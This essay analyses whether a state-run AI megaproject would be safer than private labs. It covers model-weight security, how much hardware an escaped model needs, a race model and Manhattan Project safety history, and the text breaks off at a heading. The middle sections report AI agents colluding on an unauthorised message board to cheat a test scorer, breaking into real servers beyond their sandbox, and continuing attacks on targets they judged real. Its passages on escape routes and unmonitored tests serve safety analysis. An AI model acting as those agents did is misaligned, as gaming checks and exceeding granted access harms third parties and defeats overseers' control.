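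The study found that American data centres rely on Chinese factories for important parts of their power and cooling equipment, and that someone could tamper with those parts for spying or sabotage. Moving production to the United States would take years, so it would be hard to secure a project quickly. A former intelligence official said the only guaranteed defence was to control every component from the mine to its final installation. The study focused on foreign spies, but a capable AI system that discovered a hidden weakness in the hardware might also be able to use it.

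The study also considers insiders a big problem. A large fraction of researchers at leading American laboratories are Chinese nationals, and it says the Chinese government uses people's family and financial ties to China, including those of US citizens, to obtain intelligence. Strict rules would cost the project many researchers, as security clearances would.

Money may not speed up security work as easily as it buys equipment. One security expert who often works with the laboratories estimated that SL4 alone would take at least one and a half to two years and a "massive investment". SL5 would almost certainly need new data centres, because builders probably can't convert existing ones. A former state hacker called it "a mega-project" and knew of no ultra-secure project of that size. Pooling the companies' chips would therefore help less, because they sit in commercial data centres that don't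 meet the standard. The project could use them at once with weaker security, or lose some of its speed by waiting for secure buildings.

The study assumes that security will be imperfect and recommends that the project balance protection against the need to stay ahead of China. As a fallback, it proposes making attacks traceable so that attackers fear retaliation. That may deter a foreign government, but an escaped AI system has no territory or economy to threaten.

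State control could also attract stronger attackers. RAND reserves SL5 for the few operations that the most capable states prioritise most, and a secret American programme to build superintelligence would be an obvious candidate. If foreign governments currently treat a private laboratory as a routine target, nationalising it could raise the security level it needs from SL4 to SL5. The project would then have to spend more to be as safe from theft as before. The increase may be smaller than this suggests, since laboratory insiders told Gladstone that states were already regularly stealing leading models' weights.

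Governments have a mixed record of keeping secrets. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. During the Manhattan Project, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. A spy in a state AI project might not need to take the model's weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of the knowledge behind better models can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. A foreign developer could use that knowledge to build a similar system under whatever controls it chose.

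### How much hardware an escaped system needs

A system that escapes its developer's computers still needs other chips to run on. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model whose weights fill one terabyte needs about 13 of them just to hold it. Many data centres could supply that. A model 100 times as large would need about 1,250 chips working closely together. Far fewer places have that many, and an owner would be more likely to notice if they were used without permission.

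A richer project can train a larger model, which would have fewer places to run if it escaped. By a common rule of thumb, developers split extra training compute about evenly between a larger model and more data, so model size grows as the square root of compute. If merging the companies gave the project four times the leading company's compute, its model would be twice as large and would need 25 chips to run instead of 13.

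If the compute needed to run a model of a given ability halves every six months, as Forethought estimated, that would cancel out the doubling in compute after half a year. An escaped copy would not get the whole benefit, because some of the savings come from new, smaller models rather than from running old weights more efficiently. It would have to find a way to shrink itself, or move to better chips as they became common. But people outside the project could soon run an equally capable model on ordinary hardware.

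Open-weight models, which anyone can download, weaken the barrier further. They have generally trailed the best closed models by months rather than years. After the July break-in, OpenAI warned that many external models, including open-source ones, would soon reach comparable capabilities. If the lag is six months, a state could spend heavily to contain a system, and six months later anyone with enough chips could run a similar one. A project two years ahead would benefit more from containment and have more time to learn how to control such systems before others had them.

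The hardware barrier also doesn't stop agents running on their developer's own chips from attacking outside computers, as happened in 2026. These agents don't need to copy any weights, and they can continue until someone switches them off.

### What happened in 2026

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their closed test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The main agent was an unreleased research model. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on a six-day investigation for METR at OpenAI's offices. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason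 was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios, and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies in a simulation. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner had left the connection open. One model recognised that its target was probably real and carried on, another began to doubt that it was in a simulation but then convinced itself that it was, and the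 newest stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic acknowledged that three cases are too few to show that newer models behave better.

None of these was a lasting escape. Anthropic found no attempt by a model to copy itself out, and both companies could stop their agents once they noticed them, but noticing took a while. OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board on 8 July, and the alert that led to their discovery came on 19 July. Anthropic didn't find its earliest incident, from April, until late July.

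The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on the separate skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet. Success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. In AISI's results from the third quarter of 2025, models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to set up copies on new machines and keep access to them. At the time, AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of them trying to copy themselves spontaneously. Even a perfect score would not mean that a model could combine the skills, or that it would try to copy itself.

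Those results are now old. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents attacked another company's servers over several days, cooperating far more than anyone had planned for. They ran on OpenAI's hardware, so the incident does not show that they could have kept a copy of themselves running elsewhere.

### Which failures money would have prevented

The agents escaped partly by finding previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI had tested. A larger security budget would help by paying for more testers, more separation between systems, and perhaps advice from government agencies that look for such flaws themselves.

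Most of the other failures would have been cheap to avoid. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it had not switched them on for these tests. It estimated that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Monitoring costs money, and OpenAI said after the incident that it was putting significantly more compute into it, so a richer project could more easily afford to run it everywhere. But OpenAI was already monitoring most of its internal coding agents, so failing to monitor a test of hacking ability looks more like misplaced priorities than a lack of funds. The company also found that models could be over 100 times less prone to break into its infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software.

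People also missed warnings. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue, according to Axios. When the security team dealt with a related incident in early July, the leaders in charge did not know what the team in May had seen. OpenAI has since told staff to pause an activity after the most serious alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

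A Manhattan-style project might make this kind of failure more likely. General Groves let each worker on the bomb project know only what the job required. Such restrictions limit what a spy can learn, but they also make it harder for someone who sees an AI agent behave oddly to find the person who would understand why the behavior matters.

Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. Someone needed to check that the test machines were offline, which would have taken very little effort. Once the company looked, it found all three incidents within two days. A state project that worked through contractors would involve many more organisations that could misunderstand one another in the same way.

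OpenAI's training was also at fault, since it had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for getting round restrictions. The difficulty of the tasks made this worse. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board during the incident were among those 198. Money for alignment research might reduce such behaviour, and might do more good than stronger containment of the same agents.

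These judgements rely heavily on what the companies said about themselves. OpenAI limited the METR investigation to the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, so the investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or whether its planned fixes would work.

### Systems built to break in

A state that wanted an AI system for military or cyber operations would have a reason to connect it to other systems. The case for isolation assumes that the project has little reason to do so. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, cites a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations with AI. *America's Superintelligence Project* recommends that a national project integrate new capabilities into offensive activities as soon as they appear.

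A system that attacks foreign networks has to reach them, act there without close supervision and keep its access when defenders try to remove it. Its operators would therefore give it practice in the skills needed for a lasting escape, as well as the network connection that containment is meant to deny. In the 2026 incidents, companies were testing the models' hacking ability without the usual safeguards to measure its full extent. A cyber programme would routinely use models without those safeguards to attack real targets.

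The project could reduce the danger by keeping its strongest system isolated and sending only weaker, specialised models into foreign networks. The strongest system could find weaknesses and write plans, and people could check its work before acting on it. This would slow operations, and in a crisis commanders would want to use the strongest system directly. A project devoted to civilian research would face less of this pressure. A military project would spend more on security while training its systems to break through security, so escape would become harder only if its defences improved faster than its systems' hacking ability.

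## Whether a state project would hurry less

Most of the safety benefits described so far depend on work that takes time, such as studying one model before training the next or building secure sites. Companies are tempted to skip this work because a competitor might overtake them while they do it. A state project that absorbed those competitors would not have this reason to hurry, but it might still hurry if the government had set it up to beat a rival country.

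### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this temptation as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The probability that the winner's AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster, however careful the other teams were.

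Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given the others' choices (a Nash equilibrium).

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to reality in 2013, since developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. A team that lowers its safety level, s, by a small amount, d, raises its chance of winning by d/µ. Winning instead of an equally careful rival is worth s × e to it. But with n teams, it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has added d to the risk of disaster. The gain and the cost balance when:

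s = µ / (e × n)

If the result is above 1, every team chooses complete safety. With µ and e both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%.

The maximum, µ, represents how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When it is large, teams usually differ so much in capability that a little recklessness seldom changes who wins. When it is close to 0, almost any team can win by being slightly more reckless than the rest, so they all end up taking no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little about µ because it depends largely on the technology.

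If every team knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, e (or 1, if that is lower). Suppose it leads by 0.2 and enmity is 0.4, so it chooses a safety level of 0.5. The second team could overtake it only by cutting its own safety level below 0.3, which would give it slightly less than a 30% chance of a success worth 1. If the second team stays behind, the leader has a 50% chance of a success worth 0.6 to the second team. Staying behind is therefore worth 0.3 on average, so the second team gains nothing by racing harder. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would have a reason to overtake it.

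Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams know their own capabilities, whether or not they also know each other's. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, while teams that know everyone's take risks when the race is close. A secret state project might reduce the danger by hiding its progress from rivals, though secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

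More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. In that case, extra teams make it less likely that a weak, reckless one wins. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, for example, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

### Fewer rivals and more enmity

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging domestic developers as one remedy. Suppose four American companies and one Chinese company are racing, with an enmity of 0.4 and µ at 1. If the US government merges the American companies, two teams remain. The enmity levels are invented, but the percentages follow from the paper's formulas.

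| Race | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, enmity 0.4 | 50% | 68% | 60% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.4 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

The merger makes the race much safer if enmity stays the same. But if a declared national project turns a commercial contest into one between hostile states, almost all the benefit disappears, and with full information the race becomes more dangerous than it was before the merger.

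Enmity would plausibly rise, because a government that comes second to a hostile state may fear for its country's security, whereas an American company beaten by another loses customers and perhaps its investors' money. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control. Taken literally, the slogan implies an enmity above 1, a case that Armstrong and colleagues left out of their model.

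The table may overstate the problem. In the model, every team feels the same enmity towards every other, but American companies may already fear a Chinese success far more than one another's. In that case, a merger would raise the average enmity by removing the friendlier rivals, without making anyone more hostile. The danger would increase only if the project changed how the American and Chinese governments saw each other.

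The model also doesn't account for a merged project being stronger than any of the companies it replaced. With full information, a longer lead allows more safety, but if enmity rises from 0.4 to 1, the lead must be two and a half times as long to allow the same level of safety.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a secure lead

*IV. The Project*, part of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, argues for a state project with a long lead. He expects officials to change their minds about AI as suddenly as they did about Covid in March 2020, when the country shut down within weeks and Congress approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. The trigger might be an AI that hacks critical systems by itself, or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading laboratories. He predicts that the project will be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. He thinks the government would probably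 work with the laboratories as the Pentagon does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and that the laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily.

He also considers the project the least bad option. He thinks private laboratories can't keep their models from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command what may be the most powerful weapon in the world. Competition could also push all the laboratories to race through the most dangerous period. They might want to "spend some of our lead" on safety, but none could safely do so unless the others agreed. A project with a single chain of command would need only one decision to slow down for safety.

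*Situational Awareness*, in its chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", describes how a state project might hurry less. The project could delay for six months while AI systems were rapidly improving one another, or give a large share of its compute to alignment research. According to the chapter, a two-month lead over China would leave no margin for either. With a two-year lead, the project would have time to deal with safety problems and could offer China a deal once China saw that it was going to lose. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference.

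American developers probably don't have a two-year lead now, since open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by only months. If China were six months behind, and merging the American companies gained the extra year that Berg and Ho estimated, the project would lead by a year and a half. A six-month delay would use a third of that lead. This calculation assumes that China doesn't speed up in response or steal the weights.

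A government might also start too late. Aschenbrenner expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted", as he says it was with the atomic bomb. Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research. When the British concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, the American committee ignored their report for months. A project that began during the most dangerous period would have to build secure sites, merge rival teams and train new models all at once, leaving little time for caution. Aschenbrenner wants it to start a couple of years earlier for this reason, and even then he isn't confident it would be competent.

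### Whether a government would spend its lead

Aschenbrenner values a lead because it provides a margin for safety, but he also argues that a lead of a few months could be militarily decisive. To use that margin, officials who believed both claims would have to give up months of what they considered a decisive advantage because of ambiguous safety tests. He imagines them considering a three-month delay to a training run just as they receive intelligence that China may have stolen the weights and be racing ahead, but he doesn't say what they should do.

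The public case for a state project gives some idea of how its leaders would decide whether to slow down. In Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), an interviewer asked Commissioner Kuiken how the US-China Commission had weighed the danger of losing control of AGI when it called for a Manhattan-style project. He answered that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government, though he acknowledged risks that people would have to confront along the way. This attitude extends beyond the commission and across parties. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a strategy under President Biden of doing everything possible to stop China from reaching AGI first, and in October 2026 Jay Clayton stressed the risk of not being first. A government that had told Congress every month counted would find it hard to justify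 a six-month delay.

A state project would also have to know how long its lead was. If intelligence agencies estimated the lead at three to eighteen months, a government that feared losing would probably act as if it had three. The United States made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when it greatly overestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. This "missile gap" became an argument for building more American missiles.

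The original Manhattan Project gives little reason to expect that a state project would hurry less. Gwern observes in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* that its leaders carried on after it had become obvious that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious bomb project. They had started because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first, and by then they had an ample lead. The war with Japan gave them another reason to hurry, but the leaders of an AI project could easily find other reasons too.

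The project did take at least one danger seriously. Some of its scientists feared that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk would be acceptable, and Compton said three in a million. Calculations put the risk below that, so the test went ahead. This shows that people in a state crash programme can set a very strict limit, but not that they would have accepted a long delay to meet it, because no delay was needed.

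Gwern mainly asks what a winner would do with a year's lead. It could sabotage its rivals' projects, threaten them with air strikes, share the technology, or do nothing and enjoy faster growth until they caught up. He doubts that a government would carry out the drastic options, and asks advocates to say which one they have in mind. If the goal is control, doing nothing drastic might be acceptable. The project could spend the year learning to control its systems and then share what it had learned, which would be worthwhile even if rivals caught up. But officials who had promised victory would probably think the project had wasted its lead.

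### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival would try to stop a Manhattan-style project before it had a large enough lead to slow down. They imagine the United States sending AI chips to a desert compound with the stated aim of gaining a monopoly on superintelligence. China would have reason to act because the system could escape American control and endanger everyone, or stay under control and give the United States power over China. Satellites could easily find the compound, and China could attack it.

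They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A country could start by spying on a rival's laboratory, then secretly corrupt its training runs or make its chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly attack the data centre's computers, cooling or power supply, and eventually bomb it. They argue that building underground would not solve the problem, because construction would take three to five times as long, the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage the site before it opened.

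If the threat of attack worked, it would slow everyone down, because no country could rush towards superintelligence without expecting to be attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues think this stalemate would prevent many of the ways people could lose control of AI. They propose making it more stable with inspections, clear rules about which projects justify an attack, and data centres far from cities. Since the extra time would come from the threat, a country wouldn't need a huge project to get it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an openly declared bid for superintelligence to end most often in extreme escalation.

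One reply is that a rival may not know when to attack. A missile launch is hard to mistake, but a training run that produces a dangerous AI can look much like one that produces a better chatbot. Satellites can spot a large data centre but not a better algorithm. Inspections would help, but countries would have to agree to them while each feared losing the race.

Sabotage might also do little more than delay a project. A developer can restart a spoiled training run from an earlier copy, so attackers may have to strike repeatedly. Every attack on a nuclear-armed country would risk retaliation, and a government that doubted its rival would take that risk might not slow down. One that expected an attack might try to finish before it came, or disperse and hide its work. Aschenbrenner expects strong incentives for a first strike but, unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, he wants the state to run the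 project, partly so that it can protect the data centres.

The threat is not specific to state projects either. Hendrycks and colleagues say that powerful corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". If MAIM was already the default in 2025, as they claim, it should have restrained those companies too. The companies have since kept building very large, visible data centres and training much more capable models. Perhaps foreign governments don't yet consider commercial projects threatening enough to attack. In that case, a state project that announced a bid for dominance would create a danger of attack that earlier private projects had avoided.

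### Whether there is a prize worth racing for

The race is less dangerous if coming second is tolerable. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Lawfare), Chessen and Martell (2025) expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology and think the country that applies it most widely will benefit most. They argue that it will not be a "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a decisive advantage. In the racing model, this would mean low enmity, because a country could still do well with an AI that someone else had built first.

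Chessen, who works at RAND, and Martell, a former chief AI officer at the Pentagon, also think a militarised race could go badly for the United States. China was planning 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035, and was adding generating capacity about five times as fast as the United States. It could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. They would prefer a public, civilian programme like Apollo, with money for safety research and careful diplomacy with China.

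Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence could speed up every kind of military research at once. He compares a lead of one to three years to the advantage over Iraq in 1991 of the American-led coalition, whose weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead. Someone would still have to manufacture the new weapons, and he assumes robots would build more factories very quickly. The disagreement is largely about how fast ideas could turn into working equipment. Early systems would only begin that process, so they are less likely to be decisive on their own. But how much a government hurried would depend on what its officials believed about AI, and a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would tend to attract people who believed AI could be a decisive weapon.

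An Apollo-style programme might hurry too. Apollo was a race against the Soviet Union with a public deadline, and in January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts. NASA then waited more than twenty months before it launched a crew, although the race continued. So a state project can pause, at least after an obvious accident. A loss of control over an AI system might be much harder to notice, or might do more damage before anyone could stop it.

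In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024), the president of the Future of Life Institute, argues that no one could win such a race and calls it a "suicide race". He argues that any system better than people at general problem-solving would also be better at AI research and could improve itself at a terrifying rate. Competitors would have no opportunity to solve the problem of control, and they would have every incentive to hand decisions to the AI. He wants the United States instead to build AI tools that strengthen industry, science and defence.

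Tegmark's objection applies to a private race as well, so by itself it doesn't favour companies over a state. It is also too strong as a claim about how competitors behave, since private developers paused some of their work in 2026. He is mainly concerned with systems that outperform people generally, and a state project might be able to study weaker systems first. But he would be right about a state project that hurried past each early system on the way to AGI.

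### How China might respond

Whether a declared project would start a race depends partly on whether a race with the Chinese government is already under way. The Commission thought it was in 2024, but Lovely, in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, called its evidence threadbare. The Wire China has also argued that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The sceptic has the better case on government policy, because there was no clear sign that senior officials expected AGI soon and no central programme to build it. The believer could point to more high-level meetings and new investment after the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

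This had not changed fundamentally by mid-2026, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* The article describes a government that steers its AI companies through licences, public contracts and access to compute, and has little need to seize them. A takeover could drive away the engineers and slow the experiments that made the companies useful. The article found no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories were deeply involved in the country's military industry.

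An American project could change this. During two weeks of informal conversations in China, one visitor asked what might make the country take AGI seriously. Most people did not know, but one suggestion was that a prominent, state-led American project would be the fastest way, especially if its stated aim was American dominance. This is only one suggestion, but it fits The Cairo Review's analysis of what might push Beijing towards stricter control. The article gives most weight to evidence that American or allied laboratories had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms with their own interests. Beijing would probably begin with tighter licensing, compulsory government access to models and control over who gets compute.

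Pressure from the United States may already have pushed China to develop AI faster. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* draws on conversations with Chinese experts in Tokyo. It concludes that American restrictions have failed to slow Chinese technology in general, and that the same cycle of restriction followed by progress seems to be repeating in AI. It acknowledges that nobody can know how the industry would have developed without the restrictions. Still, a Chinese government that felt threatened by a state project might well respond by investing more.

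The Genesis Mission was a mild test of China's reaction. According to the South China Morning Post, the order that created the mission calls it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Li (2025), who directs a technology and security institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations in Beijing, responded calmly in *America's Genesis Mission*, arguing that concentrating resources on a single breakthrough does not suit AI. But the mission does not train frontier models, so his response is weak evidence of how China would react to a project that did.

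Some of the extra enmity may arise without a declared project. The Cairo Review reports that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and the presence of the company's engineers at the National Security Agency, convinced Chinese analysts that Washington would put national security above a company's own values. American analysts often assume that the Chinese state already controls Chinese companies in practice. If each government already treats the other's companies as arms of the state, a formal merger would raise enmity by less than the jump from 0.4 to 1 in the example.

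The United States and China were also discussing AI with each other. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*, recorded shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on 24 September 2026, discusses proposals for AI diplomacy ahead of their first talks devoted to AI. After the visit, the United States announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Cairo Review had expected such talks to help with crises at best and to leave the race for more capable models largely unaffected.

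## Whether the resources would be spent on safety

Step 2 of the argument holds only if a state project with time for safety would also spend money and staff on it. But once a government has set the mission of a programme, the programme's managers judge each expense by how much it helps that mission, and they most readily fund safety work that also helps the project succeed.

The Manhattan Project's managers had a tighter limit on time than on money, because they wanted a bomb before Germany had one and before the war ended. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) puts uranium separation at about 60% of the budget and all the scientific work at only 8%. Scientists were cheap but very scarce. Safety measures that needed only money were therefore fairly easy to get, while those that took up physicists' time or delayed the schedule competed with work on the bomb.

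### Checking whether a bomb would burn the atmosphere

The fear of igniting the atmosphere began in the summer of 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion might heat the surrounding air or water enough to start nuclear fusion, which could then spread. Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders, later recalled thinking that accepting slavery under the Nazis would be better than taking any chance of ending mankind. The group immediately did further calculations, which convinced Teller and the others that the reaction could not spread.

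Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere in a secret Los Alamos report in August 1946, a year after the first test. They considered nitrogen the most dangerous fuel in the air. For a fire to spread, fusing nitrogen nuclei would have to release energy faster than the hot air lost it, mainly as radiation from its electrons. Where they were unsure, they made the more alarming assumption, for example that nitrogen nuclei fused every time they collided. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, though by a factor of only about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. A bomb would have had to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius to that temperature, far beyond anything they were considering. They still called further work highly desirable, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental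 support.

Ord gives the team credit for taking the danger seriously but thinks they checked it in poor conditions. Secrecy ruled out external review, and the scientists wanted their country to have the bomb. He compares their calculation with one for the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954. Scientists at Los Alamos had predicted an explosion of 5 megatons because they assumed that one form of lithium, lithium-7, would contribute nothing. It contributed more than the form they were counting on, and the explosion was three times as large as predicted.

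The comparison is slightly unfair to the earlier calculation. The Bravo team assumed that a material was inert, whereas the 1946 report assumed that nitrogen was as reactive as it could be, so the same kind of mistake would have been harmless. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, said physicists had ruled out ignition before the first test, according to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. But it is unclear whether the wartime calculations were as cautious as the later report, and cautious assumptions about known reactions don't protect against one that nobody has thought of.

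Ord suggests two checks the Manhattan Project could have made without giving up secrecy. One team could have looked for the strongest arguments against going ahead, and another could have analysed the problem separately to see whether it reached the same answer. Neither would have cost much money, but both would have taken physicists away from the bomb. A state AI project would have a similar problem, since the researchers best able to find a flaw in its safety work would often be the ones it most wanted for building the next model.

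### Spare capacity at Hanford

B Reactor, at Hanford in Washington state, was the first full-scale reactor for making plutonium. It had a 1,200-ton block of graphite with 2,004 aluminium tubes for uranium fuel, which workers loaded only 11 months after construction began (US Department of Energy, 2020). According to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure*, the reactor started up on 26 September 1944 and shut down the next day. The cause, at first unknown, was xenon, a product of the reaction that absorbs the neutrons needed to keep it going. The physicist John Wheeler had warned that this might happen.

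Eugene Wigner had designed the reactor with 1,500 tubes. DuPont's engineers added 504, and the extra fuel was enough to overcome the xenon. "That was the thing that saved us," DuPont's Crawford Greenewalt says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Control Room*. Some scientists had complained that DuPont was too cautious, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Dale Babcock of DuPont recalled on the Atomic Heritage Foundation's website that he and the engineer George Graves had warned of a large probability that the smaller reactor would not reach its planned power. The shield blocks were about to leave for Hanford, so the change had to be made quickly, but the company accepted the delay.

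Bankoff (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, complained that histories had played down what DuPont's engineers did. Weinberg (2004), who had worked with Wigner, replied with a second explanation. Compton had told their group to design a reactor that needed only 200 tons of uranium, because it was scarce in 1942. By the time DuPont joined, the project had much more uranium, and the added tubes took about 50 tons above Compton's limit.

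DuPont's extra tubes are some of the best evidence that large resources can provide a margin of safety, because the company couldn't have filled them if uranium had stayed scarce. But Graves wanted them so that the reactor would work. They protected the supply of plutonium and did nothing for people living nearby. The caution also came from a private contractor with its own engineering habits, and Wigner thought DuPont was unnecessarily slow. A state that replaced its contractors with a single laboratory might lose that kind of disagreement.

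### Health, accidents and waste

The Manhattan Project spent money on protecting its workers. In 1942 Compton set up a Health Division at the Chicago laboratory under Robert Stone, a radiologist. Its staff measured radiation exposure, set limits and studied the effects of radioactive materials on animals. The profession of health physics grew out of their work. As researchers learned more about plutonium, they lowered the amount allowed in a worker's body.

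Some of the Manhattan Project's safety research was abusive. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors connected with the project injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body gets rid of it, nearly all of them without informed consent. The results helped protect workers. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, the project's civilian successor, told staff to withhold documents about human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits, which protected the people responsible for the experiments.

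Two physicists at Los Alamos died after accidents with the same plutonium core. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian, working alone at night, dropped a metal brick onto the blocks he was stacking around the core. The brick reflected enough neutrons back to set off a burst of radiation, and he died 25 days later. On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold up half of a beryllium shell over the core when the screwdriver slipped. He died nine days later. The laboratory moved such experiments to remote control only after Slotin's death.

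Both accidents happened after Japan announced its surrender, when the physicists no longer needed to hurry to win the war. They had become used to working dangerously and continued to do so after the first death. An AI project might likewise keep its wartime habits after a rival dropped out, especially if nothing had yet gone badly wrong.

People outside the project faced risks from it for much longer. In 1945 Los Alamos wanted plutonium quickly, so Hanford processed some of its fuel before the radioactive iodine in it had time to decay, and the iodine escaped into the air. Most people downwind learned about it only in 1986. The builders also stored highly radioactive waste in underground steel tanks as a temporary measure. Production continued through the Cold War, and the site eventually had 177 tanks holding about 56 million gallons of waste. Dozens of the tanks have probably leaked. Most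 of this waste was produced after 1945, so wartime urgency doesn't explain all of it.

Hanford's managers fixed the xenon problem within months because it stopped production. They had less reason to fix leaking waste, which didn't stop production and would be cleaned up at someone else's expense. Managers of an AI project would have a stronger reason to prevent loss of control, because it would threaten the project as well as outsiders. But they would have to believe in the danger, and a system that hid its faults could look like a success for some time.

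### Continuing after the rival had dropped out

Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942, according to Discover. Ord observes that the Americans and British did surprisingly little spying on the German programme until after the Allied landings in France in June 1944. He thinks racing was reasonable given what they knew at the time. Einstein, who had signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to act, said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

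By the end of 1944, American investigators had found papers in Strasbourg showing how little progress the Germans had made toward a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos that December, partly for this reason, but almost everyone else stayed. The project had no procedure for reviewing whether the risks it had accepted because of Hitler were still worth taking, and it tested the bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

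Postponing safety research until the rival was beaten would be no better. Ord estimates that Soviet spies obtained key American and British ideas between two months and two years after the breakthroughs. He warns that if an AI project built its most powerful systems first and planned to make them safe afterwards, rivals would be so close behind that it would have almost no time to do so. He wants safety research to proceed alongside capability work from the start.

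### The Navy's reactors and the Sverdlovsk leak

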